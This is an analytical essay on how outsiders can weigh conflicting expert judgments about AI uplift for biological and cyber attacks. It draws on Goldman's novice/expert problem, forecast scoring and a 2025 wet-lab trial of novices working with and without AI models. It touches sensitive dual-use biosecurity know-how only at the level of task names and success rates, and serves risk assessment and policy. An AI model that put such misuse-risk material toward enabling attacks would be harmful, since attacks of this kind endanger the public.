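# Whose judgment to trust when biosecurity and security experts disagree about AI uplift

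## What the experts disagree about and how an outsider can judge them

AI uplift is the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful or dual-use task when they have access to an AI system, compared with the same person using other resources such as the internet. Dual-use work has both peaceful and hostile applications. For example, a terrorist could use the skills a vaccine maker needs to grow a virus, and a thief can use a network defender's skill at finding security holes. Much of the worry concerns biology and computer security. Several AI companies test their models for abilities in these fields, and the US and British governments have set up institutes that develop their own tests.

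Specialists disagree about what all this testing means for actual attacks. In *Anonymous answers*, a set of interviews by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, one biosecurity expert dismissed the idea that language models widen access to dangerous biology as "hyperbolic sci-fi stories". Another expected knowledge barriers to fall faster than they had once thought, and worried most about attackers who would no longer need to know which questions to ask. The interviews were already about a year old when they were published, but experts still disagree. Company executives and officials have to decide now which models to release and which safeguards to demand. Few of them can check the biology or the intrusion work themselves, so they have to decide whose judgment to trust.

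### Three components of one question

The two common measures of uplift are a ratio and a difference. The uplift ratio is the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), a worked example of how a developer might argue that its protections suffice, defines uplift as the difference in yearly risk. A ratio of 2 might describe a novice who goes from 0.1% to 0.2% or a trained worker who goes from 20% to 40%, but the trained worker's gain in percentage points is two hundred times larger.

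Either way, "how much does AI raise misuse risk?" is a compound question. A simple version of the sum is:

successful attacks per year = attempts per year × chance of success without AI × uplift ratio

Each of the three terms on the right is a component, meaning a part of the estimate that somebody could work out separately. Only the last is about AI, so an expert who thinks chatbots help very little can still reach a frightening total by believing that many people attempt attacks. How much damage a successful attack does is a separate question.

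Take four invented experts, each of whom fills in the three components for some type of attack. (A superforecaster is a generalist selected for high accuracy in past forecasting tournaments.)

| Expert | Attempts per year | Success without AI | Uplift ratio | Successes per year without AI | Successes per year with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virologist | 0.5 | 1% | 1.2 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| Threat analyst | 0.1 | 5% | 2 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
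| AI evaluator | 1 | 4% | 5 | 0.040 | 0.200 |
| Superforecaster | 0.2 | 1% | 1.5 | 0.002 | 0.003 |

The virologist and the threat analyst both expect one success in two hundred years without AI, but they differ fivefold on how many people try and fivefold on how often those people succeed. The AI evaluator's total is about 67 times the superforecaster's, and the uplift ratio accounts for a factor of only 3.3. The remaining factor of 20 comes from their different estimates of how many people try and how often they succeed unaided, so an argument about the latest model would not change it.

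Real disputes have the same structure, though the participants seldom lay it out. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, published in 2025 by the Washington think tank CSIS, contains two separate warnings. The first, that the cost and expertise needed for a biological weapon have fallen for nearly a century, is about success without AI. The second, that language models could soon lower the barriers much further, is about the uplift ratio. A reader could accept the first warning and still doubt the second.

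On the sceptical side, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, reviewed the studies available at the end of 2024 and concluded that the models of that time posed no immediate risk. They assessed "marginal risk", the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools such as the internet already allow, which is close to uplift as defined above. Of the four language-model studies they tabulated, three included an internet-only comparison, and none of those three reported a clearly significant gain. They also argued that getting information is only an early step, because an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access. The evidence they reviewed concerned what people could find out and plan. A randomised trial in which novices did physical laboratory work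 came later.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), written for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, seems at first to take the opposing view. It models one narrow scenario, in which a lone attacker or very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. Righetti puts the yearly chance of this at 0.15% today. He estimates that it would rise to 1.0% if a future AI system helped with operational planning and enabled ten more in every hundred science and engineering graduates to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza.

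The two positions are closer than their tone suggests when you compare them component by component. Righetti thinks that between 23,000 and 405,000 people could engineer a virus today, a range that includes the sceptics' figure of 30,000. His large uplift estimate is for a system he treats as hypothetical, while Peppin and colleagues were judging models that people could already use. The two sides still disagree about how soon, if ever, AI systems will have the abilities Righetti describes, and how well those abilities would carry over to laboratory work.

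His model also shows why a single uplift ratio can mislead. In it, AI raises the share of people able to make the virus from 20% to 40% among biologists with laboratory doctorates, a ratio of 2, and from 1% to 11% among science and engineering graduates, a ratio of 11. Two experts who quote these ratios may simply have different people in mind. He also assumes that the share of science and engineering graduates who would try in a given year doubles, from 0.03 to 0.06 per million, so AI can increase attempts as well as success.

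The best-documented disagreement in computer security is among the members of a single panel. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) splits the risk into the number of actors, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the harm. Its companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes estimating the risk without AI first, then asking experts how AI changes each factor. Nine security experts made two rounds of estimates for one attack scenario, with a discussion in between. They differed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities of success, partly because a probability cannot exceed 1 while the number of attackers has no upper limit. Their estimates also spread further apart when the researchers asked about AI systems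 that could solve harder benchmark tasks, so they disagreed most about systems that did not yet exist.

Murray and colleagues built nine such models, and seven showed higher risk with the AI systems of the time than without them. They advise against using the exact figures for decisions, but published them so that other experts could point to the number they reject. This is a large part of the case for estimating risk in components.

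### Four grounds for trust

People who argue over whom to believe about uplift usually appeal to one of four qualifications. The first is hands-on experience, such as a virologist's years in the lab or a penetration tester's work breaking into networks for the companies that own them. The second is policy expertise, such as knowing which groups have considered attacks and what stopped them. The third is familiarity with what current AI models can do, including when someone works hard to get the most out of them. The fourth is a record of accurate probability forecasts.

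These qualifications bear on different components. People with bench or intrusion experience can best judge how often an unaided person fails, and the analyst knows most about attempts. The AI evaluator seems best placed to judge the uplift ratio, although that ratio depends as much on what a novice makes of a model's answers as on the answers themselves. In a report from the Federation of American Scientists (2026), experts name noisy biological data and tacit laboratory knowledge, the kind people learn by doing, among the reasons uplift is hard to measure. The superforecaster claims a general skill at putting numbers on uncertain events, whichever component is in question.

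### The outsider's problem

The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave the standard formulation of how an outsider can choose between experts without having their qualifications. In *Experts* (2001), a novice faces two putative experts who contradict each other, and has no opinions of his own in the field that he trusts enough to judge between them. Goldman asks what evidence could still justify him in believing one over the other, and lists five kinds: the arguments the experts give, agreement from further experts, third parties' appraisals of the experts, evidence of interests and biases, and track records.

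Arguments are of limited help to an outsider because many of their premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot tell whether they are true. A minister who hears that a chatbot cannot teach someone to keep a cell culture alive has no way to check. But she can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other rebuts none, which Goldman considers a fair but inconclusive sign of greater knowledge. He also warns that people can rehearse fluency.

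Third-party appraisals, such as degrees, professional posts and accreditation, are easy to look up. They are of limited use in the uplift debate because nearly everyone has some, in different subjects. Goldman's distinction between strong and weak expertise is more helpful here. An expert in the strong sense knows the answers to a field's main questions, while an expert in the weak sense knows the evidence and who holds which view. Someone can master the literature on AI and biological weapons without being good at predicting whether a novice in a laboratory will succeed.

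Goldman illustrates the effect of interests with a study of research reports on cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors and 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Several sides of the uplift debate also have interests. A company that sells a model would like the uplift to be small, and an institute whose budget depends on the threat has some reason to find it large. Such interests need not involve lying to bias a judgment. Goldman considers bias harder to detect when a whole community shares it, because its members then corroborate one another and an outsider sees only agreement.

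That bears directly on counting heads, the method most people would try first. Goldman's objection is easiest to see with numbers. Let H be the claim that current models at least double a novice's chance of success, and suppose the novice starts at even odds. Expert X is the sort of person who would endorse H 80% of the time if it were true and 40% of the time if it were false. Hearing X endorse it should double the odds, to 2 to 1, or 67%. Now Y endorses it too. The combined weight of the two opinions is

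[P(X endorses, if H) ÷ P(X endorses, if not H)] × [P(Y endorses given that X does, if H) ÷ P(Y endorses given that X does, if not H)]

If Y is as good as X and reached the view independently, the second bracket is also 2, and the odds go to 4 to 1, or 80%. If Y repeats whatever X says, the second bracket is 1 ÷ 1, and the novice should stay at 67%, however many others repeat it too. The same is true of anyone who is just as likely to follow X when X is wrong as when X is right. Before giving Y's agreement any weight, the novice needs some reason to think that Y would have caught X's mistake.

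Some of the agreement in the uplift literature comes from sources that are not independent. Peppin and colleagues point out that the same contractor, Gryphon Scientific, took part in most of the studies they reviewed, including all three with an internet-only comparison. Those three results may all be correct, but they are weaker evidence than three from unrelated groups. On the other side, six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed Righetti's model and gave their own estimates. Their medians rise from 0.1% a year to 0.6%, close to his 0.15% and 1.0%. They produced those numbers while assessing his, so their agreement is weaker support than eleven independent estimates would have been.

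Coady disputes Goldman's rule about copies in *When experts disagree*. He grants that going by the numbers is often a bad idea, but says the principle behind Goldman's argument doesn't hold in general and the formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. Followers can matter, for example, if they chose their leader with some skill, because the size of the following is then evidence about the leader. In the uplift debate, an outsider will rarely know whether the people who cite a particular biosecurity authority picked that authority on the merits.

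Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, because a claim that only experts can assess today may be one that anyone can check later. Few people in 2001 could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to look up and see. A person who keeps making such predictions and keeps being right must know something, even if the novice never learns how. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a 2024 reply, questions whether the broader strategy of judging the experts instead of the issue reliably leaves a novice with better-justified beliefs. Track records are also hard to use for AI uplift, because there have been hardly any large attacks to check predictions against.

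### When experience teaches

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) offers a test of what an expert can have learned from a career in which the event in question never happened. It sets two conditions for trusting a professional's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the person must have had long practice in it with quick, clear feedback. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed on these conditions even though they had expected to disagree, since Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgment and Klein had spent his admiring the snap decisions of firefighters.

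A fire commander who senses that a floor is about to give way passes the test, because buildings give signs before they collapse and the commander has seen many fires. A stock picker fails, because any public cue to a share's future is already in the price. Kahneman and Klein say long-range political forecasts fail too, citing the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that highly educated specialists did no better at them than attentive newspaper readers. Feedback can also mislead, as in a story they borrow about an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue with unwashed hands, which spread the disease and made his hunches come true.

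Large attacks fail the test badly. Righetti estimates today's risk at 0.15% a year, which implies an average wait of more than 600 years for one epidemic of the kind he models, so nobody has had practice predicting them. Cybersecurity does somewhat better because ordinary intrusions happen constantly and investigators see many of them, but almost nobody has experience of an attack that cripples a country's power supply.

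The test is more useful when applied to each component of the question separately, because experts are better placed to judge some than others. A virologist sees experiments fail every week and quickly learns why. That is excellent training for judging how often an unaided beginner would fail, but almost no help in judging how many people want to try. Kahneman and Klein call this pattern "fractionated expertise" and think it is the norm in most professions: the same person has real skill in some tasks and little in closely related ones, and cannot easily tell which are which. An AI evaluator gets fast, clear feedback on whether a model passes a written biology test. If written scores turn out to be a poor guide to success at the bench, that feedback could give the evaluator misplaced confidence, much as the results of his unwashed hands did for the physician.

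Kahneman and Klein also conclude that how sure people feel is an unreliable sign of whether they are right, because thin evidence that happens to fit together feels convincing. The test covers only intuition, the judgment that arrives without visible steps. An analyst who counts past incidents and multiplies is not relying on intuition, and an outsider can inspect the count.

### Scoring probabilities

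When the outcomes of an expert's forecasts are known, an outsider can measure the expert's calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, it should rain on about thirty of them. For quantities such as attempts per year, about nine in ten of an expert's 90% ranges should contain the true value.

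Calibration alone is easy to achieve, since a very wide range will nearly always contain the answer. Judging experts therefore also requires looking at informativeness, which is how narrow their stated ranges are. Righetti's 90% range for the yearly chance without AI help runs from 0.02% to 1.4%, a seventyfold spread. That width may well reflect his real uncertainty, but it also means that his range for the AI scenario, 0.15% to 13%, overlaps most of the lower range, and a decision-maker has to accept that.

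The most common single grade for yes-or-no forecasts is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, averaged over all the questions. Lower is better. Suppose expert A gives an event 80% and expert B gives it 60%:

- If it happens, A scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and B scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16.
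- If it does not happen, A scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 and B scores (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36.

The Brier score squares the error in each forecast, so a confident forecast scores well when it is right and much worse when it is wrong. Squaring also means that a forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely gets the best expected score by saying 70%, so nobody gains by exaggerating or hedging. The score rewards more than calibration. On questions where half the events happen, someone who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25, where lower is better. Someone who says 90% or 10%, and is right nine times in ten, is equally well calibrated and scores 0.09.

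The Brier score is nearly useless for rare disasters. If one expert puts the chance of a catastrophic attack at 1% a year, another puts it at 0.1%, and the first is correct, the second still gets the better score in any year without an attack. The chance of ten years without an attack is about 90%, so after a decade the expert who was wrong by a factor of ten would very probably be ahead. It would take something like two thousand years of scores to tell the two apart with any confidence. Organisers of expert panels therefore have to score their members on other material, such as seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon know, and then argue that skill on those questions carries over to forecasting attacks.

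## Laboratory experience and the wet-lab trial that tested it

Biologists who have spent years at the bench have an obvious claim to be heard on AI uplift because they have seen many experiments fail. Outsiders got a rare chance to check that claim in February 2026, when the nonprofit Active Site published a randomised trial of beginners doing wet-lab work (physical laboratory work) with and without AI. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked virologists, biosecurity experts and superforecasters to predict the results before they came out. The trial therefore supplies seed questions on two components of the risk estimate, the success rate without AI and the uplift ratio.

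### What people learn at the bench

Much of what a biologist knows is tacit. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) wrote *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* for SecureBio, a nonprofit that builds tests of what AI models know about virology. They define tacit knowledge as skills and insights that people have but find difficult to write down or teach. This includes judgment that experts could write down but usually don't, physical skill that comes only with practice, and know-how spread across a team. Published methods leave out much of this knowledge.

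Bench work also teaches people how failures at separate tasks add up. The Active Site trial's planners expected unaided beginners to succeed 53%, 58.5% and 42% of the time at its three main tasks. If success at each task were independent, only 13% of people would complete all three. The planners assumed that people who succeeded at one task would be somewhat more likely to succeed at the others, which raised their estimate to 18.8%.

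Kathleen Vogel and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley are the scholars best known for applying the idea of tacit knowledge to biological weapons. Broadly, they argue that a would-be attacker with a complete recipe still lacks the know-how to make it work, and cannot get that know-how by reading. On this view, a chatbot's written instructions may change little, even if the model was trained on every textbook. Jia and colleagues cite Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book *Barriers to Bioweapons* for the "tricks of the trade" that a difficult protocol demands. The virologist Michael Imperiale similarly says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that producing a virus takes more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping.

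Jia and colleagues think people overrate this barrier because "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills that take very different lengths of time to learn. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs weeks to months to learn to recognise common failures and years to learn to diagnose undocumented ones. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only the foundational skills, which are already widespread, and note that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related fields in 2022. Most of those graduates had teachers, though, so the figure is little evidence of what someone could learn alone.

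AI models might now do some of the teaching. OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to an essay from METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Hindustan Times reports that three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 troubleshooting questions, while the latest models scored between 55% and 61%. If diagnosing failures is the scarce skill, a model that does it better than most virologists should make lab work easier for beginners, provided they can describe what went wrong well enough to get the right diagnosis and can tell a good answer from a bad one.

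Virologists get little practice at judging either of those things. The novices they meet have usually chosen the subject and passed courses in it, and can ask someone nearby for help when an experiment fails. Few virologists have watched a person with no lab experience work alone for two months. By Kahneman and Klein's test, they may have had plenty of feedback, but on the wrong kind of beginner. And when virologists test a model themselves, they know enough to notice many of its mistakes.

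### The Active Site trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people in the Boston area, none of whom had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. The researchers gave everyone four hours of training in using AI. They then randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Participants came to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

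The trial modelled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence as separate tasks with harmless materials. The tasks were a warm-up in measuring liquids, followed by growing human cells, joining pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. Staff told participants the goal of each task but gave them no method. Participants had to choose their own supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. Hong and colleagues registered in advance that their main outcome would be the share of participants who completed cell culture, cloning and virus production. Vogel sat on the advisory board they consulted about the design.

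Five people without AI and four people with it completed all three core tasks. Some of the single-task rates in the table are calculated from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues report.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 78% | 82% | 1.05 |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 1.25 |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 |
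| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

With only nine successes in total, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of 0.79 runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. None of the single-task differences was statistically significant in the full group. Cell culture came closest, and its difference was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session. People with AI also finished cell culture about six days sooner, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

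Hong and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to all five tasks. It assumes that AI's effect on one task resembles its effect on the others, so tasks with many successes help to estimate the effect on tasks with few. It also allows for differences in participants' ability. For a typical task of this kind, the model estimates an uplift ratio of 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the true ratio is above 1. For the core sequence, it estimates 1.32. These are probably better estimates than 0.79, because they draw on much more of the data. But the researchers turned to the model after the planned test had too few successes, and an analysis chosen that late deserves less trust than one chosen in advance.

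The trial was too small because the beginners did much worse than expected. The planners had assumed success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the success rate the internet-only group actually achieved, Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which at that level means AI nearly doubling the success rate. A smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory had the opposite problem. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, gave ten employees with no laboratory experience a simpler three-day task and two attempts at it. Three of the five with only the internet succeeded, as did four of the five who also had ChatGPT. Most people could do the task without AI, which left little room for it to help, and staff also advised anyone who got stuck.

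It is hard to say how well the Active Site results apply to a real attacker, because some of the trial's conditions were easier than an attacker's and others were harder. Participants got a working laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to find, and some of the tasks were simpler than the real ones. They were also probably cleverer than most people, since those who took a puzzle-based reasoning test averaged about 115, compared with a population average of 100. On the other hand, they had only eight weeks, and many may not have known how to get the most out of AI. Luca Righetti, who built the bioterrorism model described earlier and was also a senior author of the trial, stresses this in the METR essay, noting that 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, though AI can sometimes diagnose a problem from one. But Hong and colleagues found that the people who used AI most,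 or uploaded the most pictures, were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture.

### Whether hands or advice held the beginners back

The pattern across the tasks supports the tacit-knowledge side less than the null result seems to. Cell culture relies on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, skills that people traditionally learn from a mentor. Yet 55% of the unaided beginners managed it. Hong and colleagues say this was much higher than they had anticipated, although their planning figure was 53%. The unaided group fell far short of the planning figures in cloning (18% against 58.5%) and virus production (12% against 42%).

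Cloning involves a good deal of desk work, because a person has to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method for joining them before starting in the lab. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), by researchers at SecureBio and the think tank RAND, uses the notebooks and AI conversations of the 77 people in the AI group to examine where they went wrong. Of these, 60 ordered materials, and the original study counted 56 of them as ordering the right ones. But many had ordered several pieces of DNA, and the notebooks showed that they often used the wrong ones. By the last attempt, only 33 had the right pieces, only 29 of those also used a suitable method, and 12 succeeded.

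On this count, 31 people failed because of a choice they could have made at a desk, and 17 failed after choosing correctly. Rodriguez and colleagues put the success rate of the hands-on part at up to 41% (12 out of 29). They blame much of the failure on wrong answers from the models. Joe Torres, the trial's other senior author, had already told reporters that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times. Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes.

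If all 60 had chosen correctly and then succeeded 41% of the time, about 25 of the 77 would have finished the cloning task. That is 32%, compared with 18% in the internet-only group, for an uplift ratio of about 1.75. This estimate is generous, since the people who chose correctly in 2025 were probably also better at lab work than the rest. SecureBio also works on AI and biological risk, so it has the kind of interest in the answer that Goldman tells novices to look for. Still, the counts come from notebooks that others could check, and they weaken the idea that poor bench skills alone explain the result.

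Other observations do support the tacit-knowledge side. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a movement that text can only describe. An early version of the study at Los Alamos used a ChatGPT model that could talk and process video, and it repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none.

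The Active Site participants also changed their opinions of AI between the second week and the eighth. Those who had AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups spent eight weeks in the same laboratory, but only the first had used AI there.

### What the forecasters expected

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute collected from 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Each forecaster predicted what share of each group in the trial would complete the three core tasks. The table gives the median forecasts, the figures the planners used, and the gains from AI calculated from them.

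| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Implied uplift ratio | Implied gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 | 8 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 | 10 |
| Virologists and biosecurity experts together | 20% | 40% | 2.0 | 20 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 | 15 |
| The trial's planners | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 | 22 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 | −1 |

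Every group was too optimistic about the beginners and expected AI to help more than it did. But the virologists made the largest error on the question where bench experience should have helped them most, how many beginners would finish without AI. They expected 30%, more than four times the actual rate. Chance in the trial cannot explain an error that large, because five successes among 76 people are compatible with a true rate between about 3% and 14%. The superforecasters' forecast of 8% falls within that range.

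The virologists may have pictured the students they know when making their forecasts. If the three tasks are independent, a 30% chance of finishing all of them requires roughly a 67% chance at each, which might be about right for a keen student with a supervisor. Alternatively, the virologists may have had less practice at estimating probabilities, or some of them may have misjudged how little help participants would get. The forecasts alone don't show which explanation is right.

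### Whether the virologists really did worst

Parry and colleagues conclude that the virologists performed worst of the three groups, but warn that they can't draw definitive conclusions from one noisy result. They tested the gaps between groups with t-tests, which ask how often a difference this large would turn up by chance if the groups were really alike. By convention, researchers want a probability (p) below 0.05. None of the four tests reached it:

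- Virologists against everyone else gave p = 0.179 for the internet-only group and p = 0.065 for the AI group.
- Superforecasters against the two expert groups combined gave p = 0.727 for the internet-only group and p = 0.239 for the AI group.

These tests don't quite suit the claim, because a t-test compares averages, which a few very high forecasts can shift a long way, while the percentages Parry and colleagues report alongside the tests match the group medians. The value of 0.727 is hard to reconcile with medians of 8% and 20% unless the averages were much closer together than the medians. With 17 virologists, the tests were also unlikely to detect anything but a large difference.

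Parry and colleagues also tested the ranking with a bootstrap, repeatedly drawing new random samples from their forecasters. In more than 75% of the draws, the superforecasters gave the lowest forecasts for both groups, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. They call this ordering robust, which seems a little strong, since it changed in up to a quarter of the draws.

Parry and colleagues' scores for individual forecasters are better evidence. They ranked all 77 forecasters on 12 questions whose answers were known by then, using a score that rewards both accuracy and informativeness. The top fifth consisted of ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. If the fifteen places had been assigned at random, the chance of no virologist getting one would have been about 1.5%. Parry and colleagues acknowledge that the top fifth is an arbitrary cut-off,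 and the 12 questions were all related. Even so, this result would be odd if virologists were as good as the others at predicting how beginners perform.

The virologists came closer than the superforecasters on the uplift ratio, whether judged against the observed ratio of 0.79 or the model's estimate of 1.32 for the core tasks. Their medians imply a ratio of 1.3, and the superforecasters' imply a ratio of 2. Measured in percentage points, the superforecasters were again slightly closer, with an expected gain of 8 points against the virologists' 10. The virologists therefore rank last in the panel on success rates but may well rank first on uplift ratios.

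The virologists don't deserve much credit for their ratio, however. The trial's interval for the core tasks, 0.24 to 2.62, contains both 1.3 and 2, so the data can't show which group was right about uplift. A forecaster's baseline also limits the ratio they can predict. Because success rates can't exceed 100%, someone who thinks 30% of people will succeed unaided cannot expect a ratio above 3.3, while someone who starts from 8% could expect one as high as 12.5. The virologists' modest ratio may therefore reflect their inflated baseline more than any insight into AI. And dividing one group median by another does not give the ratio that a typical member of the group had in mind.

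The trial has mostly removed the need for decision-makers to choose between these groups on the baseline. In the METR essay, Righetti calls novice ability "previously a major point of disagreement", and the trial has now measured it for one kind of beginner under one set of conditions. Virologists are still the people to ask whether those conditions resemble a real attempt and which steps the trial left out. Their estimate of how many beginners would get through those steps needs a check against something other than their experience.

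### Accuracy and beliefs about risk

Skill at predicting the trial is useful to a minister only if it comes with better judgment about attacks. To look for such a link, the institute had also asked the forecasters for the probability that in 2028 a human-caused disease outbreak, whether from a laboratory accident or a deliberate release, would kill at least 100,000 people or do at least $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3% among all 77 forecasters and 0.18% among the 15 who had predicted the trial best.

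The more accurate forecasters were less worried, but Parry and colleagues describe the difference as small, and it is tiny compared with the disagreement within each group. The middle half of estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1% in the full sample, a factor of 200, and from 0.01% to 0.725% in the accurate group. Even people who could predict how beginners would do in a laboratory disagreed enormously about the risk of an outbreak. This would make sense if they disagreed mostly about other components of the risk, such as how many people would try.

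Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the results. Their median for the outbreak fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median of the 15 most accurate fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. Estimates also moved closer together, which Parry and colleagues suggest happened because the forecasters had seen both the trial results and one another's forecasts. Agreement that comes from reading one another's forecasts isn't evidence that the forecasters are right, for the reason Goldman gives about people who repeat each other.

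The institute also asked forecasters how a different result in a future trial would change their estimates. If a repeat found 25% of the AI group succeeding and only 5% of the internet-only group, the median forecast of outbreak risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold uplift ratio in the laboratory would thus little more than double the forecast risk. One rough reading is that the forecasters acted as if beginners whom AI could help accounted for about a third of the risk, and accidents and trained people for the rest. They may also have doubted that success at the trial's tasks would fully carry over to a real attempt.

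### A repeat with newer models

The trial's figures describe models from the summer of 2025, and progress since then could have made them obsolete. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) compares the trial with a computer-based study in which novices with AI were already about four times as accurate on biology questions as those without. No repeat of the laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues reported having new models redo some of the desk work, but they still described larger uplift in the laboratory as something future studies could find.

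Righetti says that good staff are scarcer than money for trials like Active Site's. He puts that trial's cost at $1.9 million, less than his figure for one of the leading written biology tests. He would like to see similar trials about twice a year. Even a prompt repeat would lag behind the models, because by his count companies launched four new frontier models while the first trial was running.

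After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters gave a median forecast for the AI group of 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 one. The middle half of the forecasts for 2026 ran from 6% to 7.5%, or five to six successes in a group of 77 people. That is a narrow range for people who had just overestimated the same quantity by a factor of five. If Rodriguez and colleagues are right about how much the models' advice has improved, the forecasts for the next trial could be too low.

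## Intrusion experience and estimates of AI-assisted attacks

Security specialists find out whether they were right much sooner than virologists do. A penetration tester who tries to break into a client's network may know the same day whether it worked, while a virologist growing cells can wait a week or more to learn that a culture has failed. Kahneman and Klein's test for expert intuition requires regular cues and long practice with quick feedback, so intrusion work ought to train better judges than lab work does.

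### What security specialists get to see

But the feedback comes from a biased sample. Testers attack only organisations that have hired them, which probably take security more seriously than most. Incident responders see only break-ins that somebody has noticed, and malware analysts study only programs that somebody has caught. Murray and colleagues had the same problem when they looked for data on attacks without AI. Criminals publish little, mostly about their successes. Victims can report only the attacks they detect, and some keep quiet to protect their reputations.

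Incident responders can misjudge how often attacks succeed because they see only some of them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that extortion gangs make 1,000 attempts on mid-sized companies in a year and 50 succeed, a rate of 5%. Victims notice 45 of the successes because the gangs demand money, and security teams investigate 55 of the 950 failures. Responders therefore see 100 cases, 45 of them successful, and could easily conclude that such attacks work nearly half the time. They probably underestimate how often espionage succeeds, because spies who get in don't demand money and responders mostly see the clumsy ones.

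Virologists and penetration testers both know how often their own attempts failed. But testers are professionals, and few have watched many unskilled people try to break into a company, just as few virologists have watched beginners work alone. So their experience may be with the wrong kind of attacker for judging whom AI would help most.

Security knowledge also goes out of date faster than virology knowledge, because criminals and defenders keep adapting to each other. Murray and colleagues give the example of the Clop ransomware group, which was known for both locking victims' files and stealing their data, and now increasingly just steals the data. They add that ransom payments can vary widely from one year to the next. A responder's experience from three years ago may be a poor guide to this year's attacks, even if what they learned was right at the time.

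### The March 2025 workshop

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on managing AI risk, has run two studies in which security experts gave numerical estimates of AI uplift. The first, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), describes a cybercrime group that breaks into an S&P 500 company to steal data or money. The attack was split into six components, and participants estimated only one, the chance that the group succeeds in making and deploying its malware. They had to assume that the earlier steps had worked and that the group had full use of an AI model.

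The organisers told the participants that the chance without AI was 25%, a figure professional forecasters had estimated in another study. So the security experts never had to estimate that chance themselves, although their experience bears most directly on it. The virologists got that estimate wrong in the laboratory trial, and the workshop can't show whether the security experts would have done better.

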